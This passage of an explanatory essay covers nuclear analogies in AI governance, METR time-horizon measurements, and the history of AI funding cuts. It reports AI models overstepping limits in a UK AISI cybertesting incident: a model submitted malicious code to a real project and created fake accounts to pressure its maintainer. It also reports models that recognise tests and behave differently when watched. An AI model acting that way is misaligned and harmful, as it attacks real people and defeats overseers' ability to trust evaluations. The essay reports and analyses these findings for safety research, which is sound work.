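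They compared the energy that very hot air gains when nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse with the energy it loses as radiation. The fire can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Even with generous assumptions about the gain, the three physicists found that the loss was larger at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air became hotter, until the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, but reaching such temperatures would have taken bombs far larger than any then planned. According to the report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not have been enough, because a further effect would carry energy away from the electrons in the air. The physicists nevertheless recommended more work, since the argument was complicated and they had few experiments to support it.

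People who use this story in the AI debate often get it wrong. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told it as a warning to assess risks beforehand. In his version, which CSET reproduces, the physicists did the calculations only after the first test, in July 1945. Ord says they did them immediately in 1942, and the date of the written report may have misled Matheny. In another version, the physicists set off the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die. A comment connected with the AI employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* relied on this version, and *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* replies that only the original alarm is beyond doubt. Oppenheimer's line that the chances were "near zero" is at best a dramatisation.

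By the day of the test the fear had become a joke, and Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world or only New Mexico. But the chemist James Conant briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

In 2025 Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies should have to calculate the chance of losing control of a very advanced AI before releasing it, much as physicists calculated the risk of the first atomic bomb test. Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 per cent chance, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* contrasts this with the risk of slightly less than one in three million that Compton supposedly accepted before the bomb test.

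The two numbers are not comparable. The 1946 report contains no such probability, and Compton's figure seems to come from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959. The physicists compared energies, which they could do because they knew the laws that govern radiation and had a reasonable idea of how often nuclei react. Where they were unsure, they could deliberately overestimate the danger and see whether the answer changed. No known law predicts what an AI system will do from its size or design. Whether people lose control also depends on how they use the system, who else has one, and how quickly they respond to trouble. Researchers can put numbers on these factors, but the answer can change with the assumptions they choose.

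Nitrogen also behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it, but some AI models seem to recognise tests and act differently in them. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will act afterwards.

Even a calculation based on physics can be badly wrong. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 5 million tonnes of TNT. The explosion was three times as large because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Ord points out that they had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about the subject than the physicists of 1942. He doubts that the chance of a serious error in the earlier work was below 1 per cent.

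An error rate like that matters more than the calculated probability. Suppose the physicists had calculated a one in three million chance of disaster, but there was a 1 per cent chance that the calculation was wrong, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it was. The possibility of error would then add a risk of one in 100,000, thirty times the calculated figure, so checking the calculation is more useful than making it more precise.

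Ord suggests two checks that the wartime physicists could have made despite the secrecy. One group could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, and another could have studied the problem separately to see whether it reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. Both would have cost very little. Companies could make the same checks for AI without any equivalent of the nitrogen calculation, and governments could pay people with no stake in the product to do so. That supports funding independent testing. Testing a large model takes skilled staff and a lot of computing time, so it would cost more than the physicists' checks, but it need not cost nearly as much as building the model.

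### Szilard's secrecy and early safety work

Szilard predicted the bomb and spent years trying to control who learned about it. Some AI safety researchers see him as a predecessor. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, published Katja Grace's 72-page study of whether Szilard's efforts had succeeded. Grace did not portray him as a hero, although the institute had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

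Szilard assigned his patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, says it is unclear whether he wanted to hide the idea or draw the military's attention to it, and that the patent did neither. His later efforts at secrecy had more effect. In March 1939 he, Teller and Fermi met to discuss whether to publish their work on chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but he accepted the majority's decision. Szilard later persuaded him to keep quiet about graphite, which slows neutrons and so helps a reactor work. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and rejected it, relying instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged.

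Even this success is doubtful. Soviet scientists published a correct measurement of graphite in a leading journal, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his results, and his April 1939 paper led several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but the Germans fell far behind for other reasons anyway.

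His best-known act was the letter that he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, warning that a bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. Roosevelt set up a committee, which spent little and achieved little. The American programme grew only after 1941, when Mark Oliphant, a physicist from Britain, visited to ask why nobody had responded to British findings. The programme spent $15 million in its first three years and more than 100 times as much in the next three. So this famous warning was also a request for money to develop the technology, and the money that eventually came paid for the bomb. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail to build a bomb.

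Ord draws a more practical lesson from the failure of wartime secrecy. Some people have proposed that AI developers build increasingly powerful systems and stop to work on safety shortly before those systems reach human-level intelligence. That plan works only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop. The Manhattan Project hid its main laboratory in the desert, yet Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages of its secrets, including a detailed description of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Ord estimates that important ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. If AI secrets leak as quickly, the leader will have rivals close behind and almost no time for safety work. Ord concludes that safety work has to happen alongside AI development.

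Of the nuclear comparisons, this one has the clearest consequence for funding, although it concerns when to spend money, not how much. It has a weakness, which Ord partly acknowledges. Among the wartime powers, only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it had unusual help from scientists who sympathised with communism. Even with the stolen secrets, it did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans, because it still had to find uranium and build the plants. Ideas for AI may leak just as easily, but a rival without enough advanced chips could also take years to use them.

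On the other hand, a thief can steal a finished AI model. What a model has learned is stored in a large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it has a working model. A country that stole the plans for a nuclear bomb still had to produce the plutonium. In this respect the leader in AI may have less time before rivals catch up than the Americans had, which makes the argument for starting early stronger than the wartime record suggests.

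### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Hatz found them by searching academic databases, preprints and the web for works that combine nuclear terms with AI, then following up their references. The works fall into four problem areas: the early development of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

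The works mostly agree on what AI and nuclear technology share. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and matter to the balance of power between states. Both could also cause global harm, which is often the main reason for comparing them.

The differences are just as well known, and each affects what money can do:

| Nuclear weapons | AI | Consequence for funding |
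|---|---|---|
| A narrow class of weapon | General-purpose software | Cutting the budget would also cut useful products |
| Governments paid for development | Private companies pay for most of it | Withdrawing public money would stop little |
| Need uranium and large plants, which inspectors can find | Software is easy to copy and hard to detect | Inspectors need methods that do not exist yet |
| Hiroshima showed everyone the danger | No comparable event | Governments disagree about whether the money is needed |

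Even in the nuclear case, agreement about the danger was not enough to bring about international control. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it, less than two years after Hiroshima. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came more than 20 years later, by which time each superpower could destroy the other.

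Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for discussing rivalry between states, shows them what not to do, and makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing because serious people once proposed something similar. She adds that researchers learn something valuable when they discover that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

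Part of this finding is unsurprising, because she left out works that discuss the comparison without examining a nuclear case in enough depth or without making recommendations. The remaining works are by people who had already found a use for nuclear history, so they cannot show how often it misleads. The review also does not test whether the recommendations were good. It shows that the comparison has several uses, but not whether researchers would have done better with aviation or medicine, which some of them also studied.

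Nuclear vocabulary fits AI only if the two technologies are more alike than Hatz allows. One of the works she reviews, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a country that tried to dominate the world with superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded. But deterrence depends on noticing what a rival is doing. A country could detect a missile launch in minutes, whereas a decisive advance in software might go unnoticed inside an ordinary data centre. People who borrow the term without considering whether rivals can detect such advances may overestimate how stable the situation is.

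Cautionary lessons from nuclear weapons also require AI to be similar, but only in the respects the lesson depends on. The Baruch Plan failed because one country had the bomb and its rival distrusted the offer, and the same could happen if one country led in AI. The fact that AI is software doesn't affect that lesson, though it would matter a great deal for a lesson about inspections.

Only the third use of the comparison, making bold ideas respectable, requires almost no similarity between the two technologies, so it also proves the least. The great powers once discussed international control of atomic energy, which shows that such a discussion is possible, but not that international control of AI would work or what it would cost. A budget depends on the details in which the technologies differ, so Hatz's finding applies much better to raising questions than to deciding how much to spend.

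The comparison can still help identify specific research to fund, namely ways to verify treaties. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, say there is no comparable way to check an AI system for dangerous behaviour before it occurs, and they want AI researchers to help develop one. Mauricio Baker, in a work included in Hatz's review, argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on the chips, which are physical and come from only a few suppliers. Governments spent decades developing ways to verify nuclear treaties, and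 they will have to fund similar work if they want AI treaties.

Eoghan Stafford and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, built a model that combines an arms race with a patent race. Under some conditions, spending on safety increases the overall risk because it makes competitors willing to release less mature systems sooner. This is only a model, but it gives a reason to doubt that safety spending always reduces risk in a race.

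### Manhattan Projects for AI

People also cite the history of nuclear weapons to support spending on developing and using AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. Neither programme was mainly meant to prevent harm. The Commission and Trump treated the building of the bomb as a success to repeat, whereas Hendrycks had the need to contain its danger in mind when he asked in 2023 for the same effort on AI as on nuclear war.

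Both readings are historically accurate. From 1942 to 1945 the American government paid to build the bomb as fast as possible, and afterwards it also paid to limit the consequences. People who believe that AI is powerful and that a rival may get it first will take the wartime program as their model, while those who fear losing control of AI will take the later efforts at limitation. Saying that AI is like nuclear weapons does not help a legislator choose between these models. The comparison can even make a warning counterproductive, as Einstein came to feel his letter had been.

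The Manhattan Project is also a strange model for AI spending. The American bomb programme cost $1.8 billion by the end of the war, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. By Ord's breakdown, roughly 80 per cent went to two sites that made uranium and plutonium, and only 8 per cent to Los Alamos and all other research and development. The government paid for those plants because no company would have built them for profit, whereas AI companies are already building data centres for profit. American private investment in AI in 2025 alone was roughly seven times the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole wartime programme. A government that paid for more data centres would mostly be adding to what investors already provide.

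A Manhattan Project for safety would be a much bigger change, and some advocates of AI safety would like one. But the bomb programme could use so much money because the physicists knew they needed a certain amount of uranium or plutonium, and they knew several ways of getting it, which they could try all at once. AI safety researchers have no agreed list of things to build. Even in the 1940s scientists were the scarce resource, and large sums would have helped little in 1934, when Szilard wanted £2,000 to find out which element to study.

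Company heads kept using the comparison in 2026, again for different purposes. At Davos in January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That is an argument for export controls, which cost the government little. In February, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in Delhi that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to coordinate AI. His proposal would require public money for inspectors. Many of the works Hatz reviewed express doubt that the agency's methods would suit software.

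In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, the venture capital firm a16z imagines that a private company called McBombalds built the atomic bomb, wrote a memo about setting fire to the atmosphere, and had a board that was uncomfortable with dropping the bomb on Japanese cities. The joke depends on who owns the technology, which is the biggest difference between the two cases. In 1945 the government owned the bomb and could ignore scientists' advice about how to use it, as it did when Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman to give Japan a chance to surrender first. Private companies now own the most capable AI models, so a government that wants more capability or more safety has to buy it from them, regulate them or build its own.

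## Whether the warnings have matched what AI systems do

People who argued about AI in 2015 drew on nuclear history partly because AI had little history of its own. By the end of 2026, there were eleven years of predictions from both sides to check.

A fair check compares each prediction with what people knew at the time and with what happened. A forecaster who announces a storm without looking at any data is guilty of hype even if the storm comes, and a careful forecaster can still be wrong. This standard applies equally to warnings that disaster is near and assurances that it is a century away.

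### Shovels, tractors and centuries

In its 2016 report on AI myths, ITIF wrote that AI systems "are no different than shovels or tractors", because they are tools that serve people. That was a fair description of most AI at the time. ITIF's examples were programs that helped people diagnose illness, predict the weather or choose clothes, and each did one job when somebody ran it. But ITIF was answering warnings about future machines, and the comparison gave no reason to expect AI to stay that way.

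METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. That is more than three working days for a person, and the model works without supervision.

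METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the original method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the time that successful attempts take. It then gives an AI model the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Anyone who needs more reliability has to set shorter tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

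These results count more clearly against ITIF's comparison than against its timetable. Atkinson thought fully autonomous machines were closer to a century away than a decade. A decade has passed and AI still does not exceed the best people at virtually everything, so he was right that ten years would not be enough. His estimate of nearer a century looks much more doubtful. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and its November estimate of the doubling time is 3.6 months. Atkinson's longer estimate would be right only if that growth slowed drastically or turned out to have little to do with autonomy.

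The guesses at the Washington panel ranged from 5 to 150 years. The five-year guess had proved wrong by the end of 2020, and nobody can check the 150-year guess until 2165. With guesses this far apart, nobody in 2015 had good evidence for a firm date, near or distant. Atkinson's confidence therefore also went beyond the evidence, which is what he accused the alarmists of doing.

### What the time horizon leaves out

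METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are like new hires who know nothing about the project. A 27-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an AI model can replace a colleague for three days. Models also do substantially worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of checking it with a program.

The figures for long tasks are also rough. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It later put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has since added longer tasks.

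The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would turn 27 hours into about 62 or 12.

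The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different flaw. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he showed that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early years of METR's chart hard to compare with later ones, but it cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the time horizon was already about an hour.

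A more serious doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the horizons he estimated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found on real work and 41 times as long as Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's models could handle real tasks of only about 12 minutes at that reliability. The gap is too large to ignore, although some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate it, and Naam had to infer METR-style horizons from another index of ability.

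If horizons on real work double as fast as METR's do, the 33-fold gap stays constant and amounts to a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks they grow far more slowly. If so, the gap is widening, and the warnings about imminent superintelligence are badly mistaken about timing.

METR's newer tests support some of his caution. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Kapoor and colleagues emphasise this gap between checkable and open-ended work. It may be narrowing, since METR rated recent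 models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### Warnings that ran ahead of events

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, is a well-known example of a warning that mostly did not come true. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, but at first published only the smallest. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's researchers feared people would misuse the larger models, for example to automate deepfakes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the decision, explains that a staged release gave the company time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

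When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI found no instance of anyone doing so. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism, and showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that any had tried. The full model that OpenAI had held back was also only slightly more convincing than the next largest version, which was already public. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the two models' text at 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10.

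OpenAI was therefore more cautious with GPT-2 than it turned out to need to be. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. It is less clear that the warning was hype when OpenAI gave it. The company had described misuse as a concern, not a certainty, and a nine-month delay was a fairly small sacrifice to find out. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, also wanted to set an example for handling riskier systems later.

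OpenAI's reassurance also has limits, because the company was reporting on its own product after only nine months and acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It expected the problems to grow as models became larger, and GPT-2's harmless record cannot show whether that forecast was right.

Some forecasts of very fast progress have missed their dates as well. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments that models might have an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was little more than two hours. Progress that year was about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate, but without a sudden jump. The scenario *AI 2027*, published that spring, forecast a score of 85 per cent by the end of August on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. Readers of the LessWrong thread noted that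 the best score was about 75 per cent, and that the scenario's faster curve predicted a four-hour horizon at 80 per cent success by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, came closer. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest 50 per cent horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought that guess was much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, although it comes from a different set of tasks. Cotra and Greenblatt both gave numbers and dates, so readers can check how accurate their forecasts were.

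Few people have predicted when an AI disaster would happen. In November 2014, Musk wrote in a comment that appeared briefly on the website Edge that something seriously dangerous might happen within five years, or ten at most. Ten years passed without an AI catastrophe. His wording was vague enough that a defender could point to some lesser harm, but if he was warning about the end of humanity, as he usually did when he talked about AI, nothing close to that happened in the time he gave.

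Most of the famous warnings give no date, so no missed deadline can prove them wrong. The absence of a catastrophe so far is also only weak evidence against them. Someone who believed in 2015 that AI had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year would still have put the chance of reaching 2026 safely at about 90 per cent, not far below the 100 per cent expected by someone who thought there was no danger.

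### The attack during a British test

Looking for the behaviour people fear is easier than waiting for a disaster. At the panel, Russell worried that a capable system would pursue a goal in ways its users did not want. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, saw an AI model do this.

AISI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks by asking them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The conditions were deliberately permissive, with the models connected to the open internet and some of their safety filters off. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

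AISI had run the challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, the company's own model, did this in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, while all the other models together did it once in 79 runs.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm but still called it a serious incident.

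*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the scenario in simulated copies of the test to examine whether the model attacked because it took everyone for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded in its written reasoning that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

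Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness explains the drop, the newer models may behave worse in real use than they did in the replays.

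Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, both critics of AI hype, argue in *「超知能」近づく？* ("Is 'Superintelligence' Near?") that the hacking incidents that summer were failures of security, and that talk of "rogue" models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They have a point about responsibility, since people made the mistakes that connected the models to the internet. AISI chose to leave its test connected, though it no longer does so by default. In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems after a misconfiguration gave them internet access they had been told they didn't have. But poor security explains only how an attack could reach a real person, not why the model attempted one, which is what AISI investigated in its replays.

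Such attacks seem to be rare when models have less opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records of the company's models' activity found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. However, most of the records showed no sign that the model had internet access, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four. By contrast, AISI's figure of one run in five comes from a test of attacking skills with safeguards off. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack someone during ordinary work.

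Neither figure is the chance of a catastrophe. How much the incident should change anyone's estimate of that chance depends on how surprising the incident would be if AI were going to turn out well. Suppose someone starts with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is within the range that researchers give in surveys, and thinks an incident like this would be 90 per cent likely if a catastrophe were coming. If they think it would be 60 per cent likely even if AI were safe, because testers are careless, their estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent. If they think it would be just 10 per cent likely if AI were safe, their estimate should rise to 50 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they show how two people could accept all of AISI's findings and still disagree about the danger.

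### Why METR thinks the risk is low

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of the company's own models, raised its rating for the danger of catastrophic harm by a misaligned model from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it, and METR did not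 change its conclusions.

This is good news about the models of July 2026, and it counts against claims that they were about to cause a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about later models. If the risk is low mainly because current models are weak, it will rise as models improve unless safeguards improve too. At METR's current rate of doubling, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If Naam is right about real work, there is more time than that rate suggests. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to cause a catastrophe, so neither rate of growth can be used to predict when one might happen.

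The same uncertainty applies to whether AI will speed up its own development. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed mainly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, as did the lack of any public report that it had automated a major field.

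By November METR was less sure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July as low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A separate METR study that month found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence for this, so outsiders cannot check it.

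## What caused earlier collapses in AI funding

In 2015, Atkinson feared that warnings about AI, true or not, would cause another AI winter. If fear of the technology can cause an AI winter, it may have caused earlier ones. Funders sharply cut AI research in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, and official reports and private letters record many of their reasons.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

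In the 1950s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the NSF began paying researchers to translate Russian by computer. By 1963 they wanted outside advice, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Laboratories chaired the committee, and its members included an AI researcher and two people who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

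The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) gave two possible reasons to fund such research. The work might be intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or it might promise to save money or meet a practical need soon. The committee decided that the agencies had paid for machine translation mostly for the second reason, and judged it by that standard.

Hutchins (1996) describes the committee's reasoning in *ALPAC*. There was no shortage of human translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. A scientist could learn to read Russian papers in 200 hours or less. Machine output was cheaper to produce than a human translation but took about twice as long to read, so human translation cost less overall for documents with more than 20 readers. Correcting the machine's output did not solve the problem, because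 the Air Force waited 109 days for corrected translations, while outside contractors could deliver in as little as 65.

Some of the committee's arguments were unfair. It printed samples from four recent systems and pointed out that a 1954 demonstration had produced more readable English, but the 1954 program translated only a small set of chosen sentences, while the later systems translated ordinary scientific text. The committee also said the government had spent some $20 million in ten years. Hutchins estimates that American spending on machine translation itself was $12–13 million, because much of the military money seems to have bought computer equipment. He still agrees that the translations were poor and that the agencies had little to show for their money.

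Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years, but the decline had begun earlier. Nelson (1967), a reporter for the journal Science, wrote that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years. The best-known project, at Georgetown University, had received no new money since 1963. Hutchins (2014) also says research continued in Canada, France and Germany. Pierce himself still supported part of the field and wanted the NSF to spend $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers.

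R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. In the same interview, he predicted that it would be freely usable within four or five years. The only danger Nelson mentioned was that translators might lose their jobs, and he thought they had little to worry about for now.

### The Lighthill report

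In Britain, the Science Research Council paid for most university work on AI and by the early 1970s was receiving more and more applications. Its chairman asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge who did not work on AI, for an independent view of the field. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council worried that British AI was not delivering the results its researchers had promised. The main centre, at Edinburgh, wanted an expensive American computer, and its leading scientists were quarrelling over administration and access to equipment.

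Lighthill may not have been entirely independent. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, draws on Lighthill's private papers and concludes that the council steered him in advance. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. Agar also attributes the criticisms to Lighthill's belief, held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.

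The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI into three kinds of work. Lighthill thought that two of them, automating practical tasks and modelling the brain on computers, had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He was most critical of the third, research on robots and general problem-solving, which was supposed to connect the other two. In his view, it had achieved so little that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

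He blamed many of the disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as a problem gets bigger. A program with ten choices at each step has 100,000 possible sequences to search after five steps and 10 billion after ten. Programs could therefore move coloured blocks around an imaginary table, but the same methods failed on realistic problems unless people supplied detailed knowledge to narrow the search.

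Lighthill had also heard predictions of superhuman AI. Respected scientists wrote to him in 1972 that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, and one called the possibilities "awe-inspiring". The predictions did not frighten him, but they led him to check how earlier ones had turned out, and he found that those had failed badly. His reaction suggests that talk of superintelligence could reduce AI funding in a way Atkinson did not consider. Atkinson's legislator believes the talk and is afraid, but a funder might instead disbelieve it and stop trusting the researchers.

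Michie defended his laboratory and asked for more money, while his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins sided with Lighthill. Funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up, as Bushell recounts, and the academic establishment did not regain confidence in the field for almost a decade.

### Congress and the Pentagon's money

The Pentagon's research agency, then called ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. It funded its favoured laboratories without holding formal competitions or specifying the results they had to deliver. Haigh writes that in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research not directly related to military needs, and that the agency added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA. After that, researchers had to justify their work more directly in military terms, and the money came with more conditions.

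This episode comes closest to the mechanism Atkinson described, because legislators restricted research money out of fear, although they feared the military rather than AI. During the Vietnam War many people thought the Pentagon was gaining too much power over universities, and the law applied to every subject the agency funded. The episode supports one part of Atkinson's argument, that a political worry can lead elected politicians to restrict research.

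### Did the 1970s winter happen?

Haigh argues that the first AI winter, often dated from 1974 to 1980, never happened. His main evidence is the growth of the AI group in the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in print during the 1970s, according to Google's database of digitised texts.

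Haigh thinks historians have paid too much attention to a few famous laboratories. Researchers there would have felt any DARPA cuts most, and they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never received a large DARPA contract.

Haigh's membership figures are good evidence that interest in AI was growing, but they do not measure funding. If total funding had stayed level while membership grew this fast, funding per member would have fallen by almost two-thirds by 1978, though this calculation means little because many members worked in other fields and did not depend on AI grants. Haigh concedes that people at the most visible laboratories may have been suffering.

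In the 1970s interest in AI rose in the United States, while funding fell in Britain and perhaps at the leading American laboratories. So Haigh is probably right that "winter", which implies a fall in both interest and funding, is the wrong word for the decade as a whole, but the British cuts still need an explanation.

### The expert systems boom

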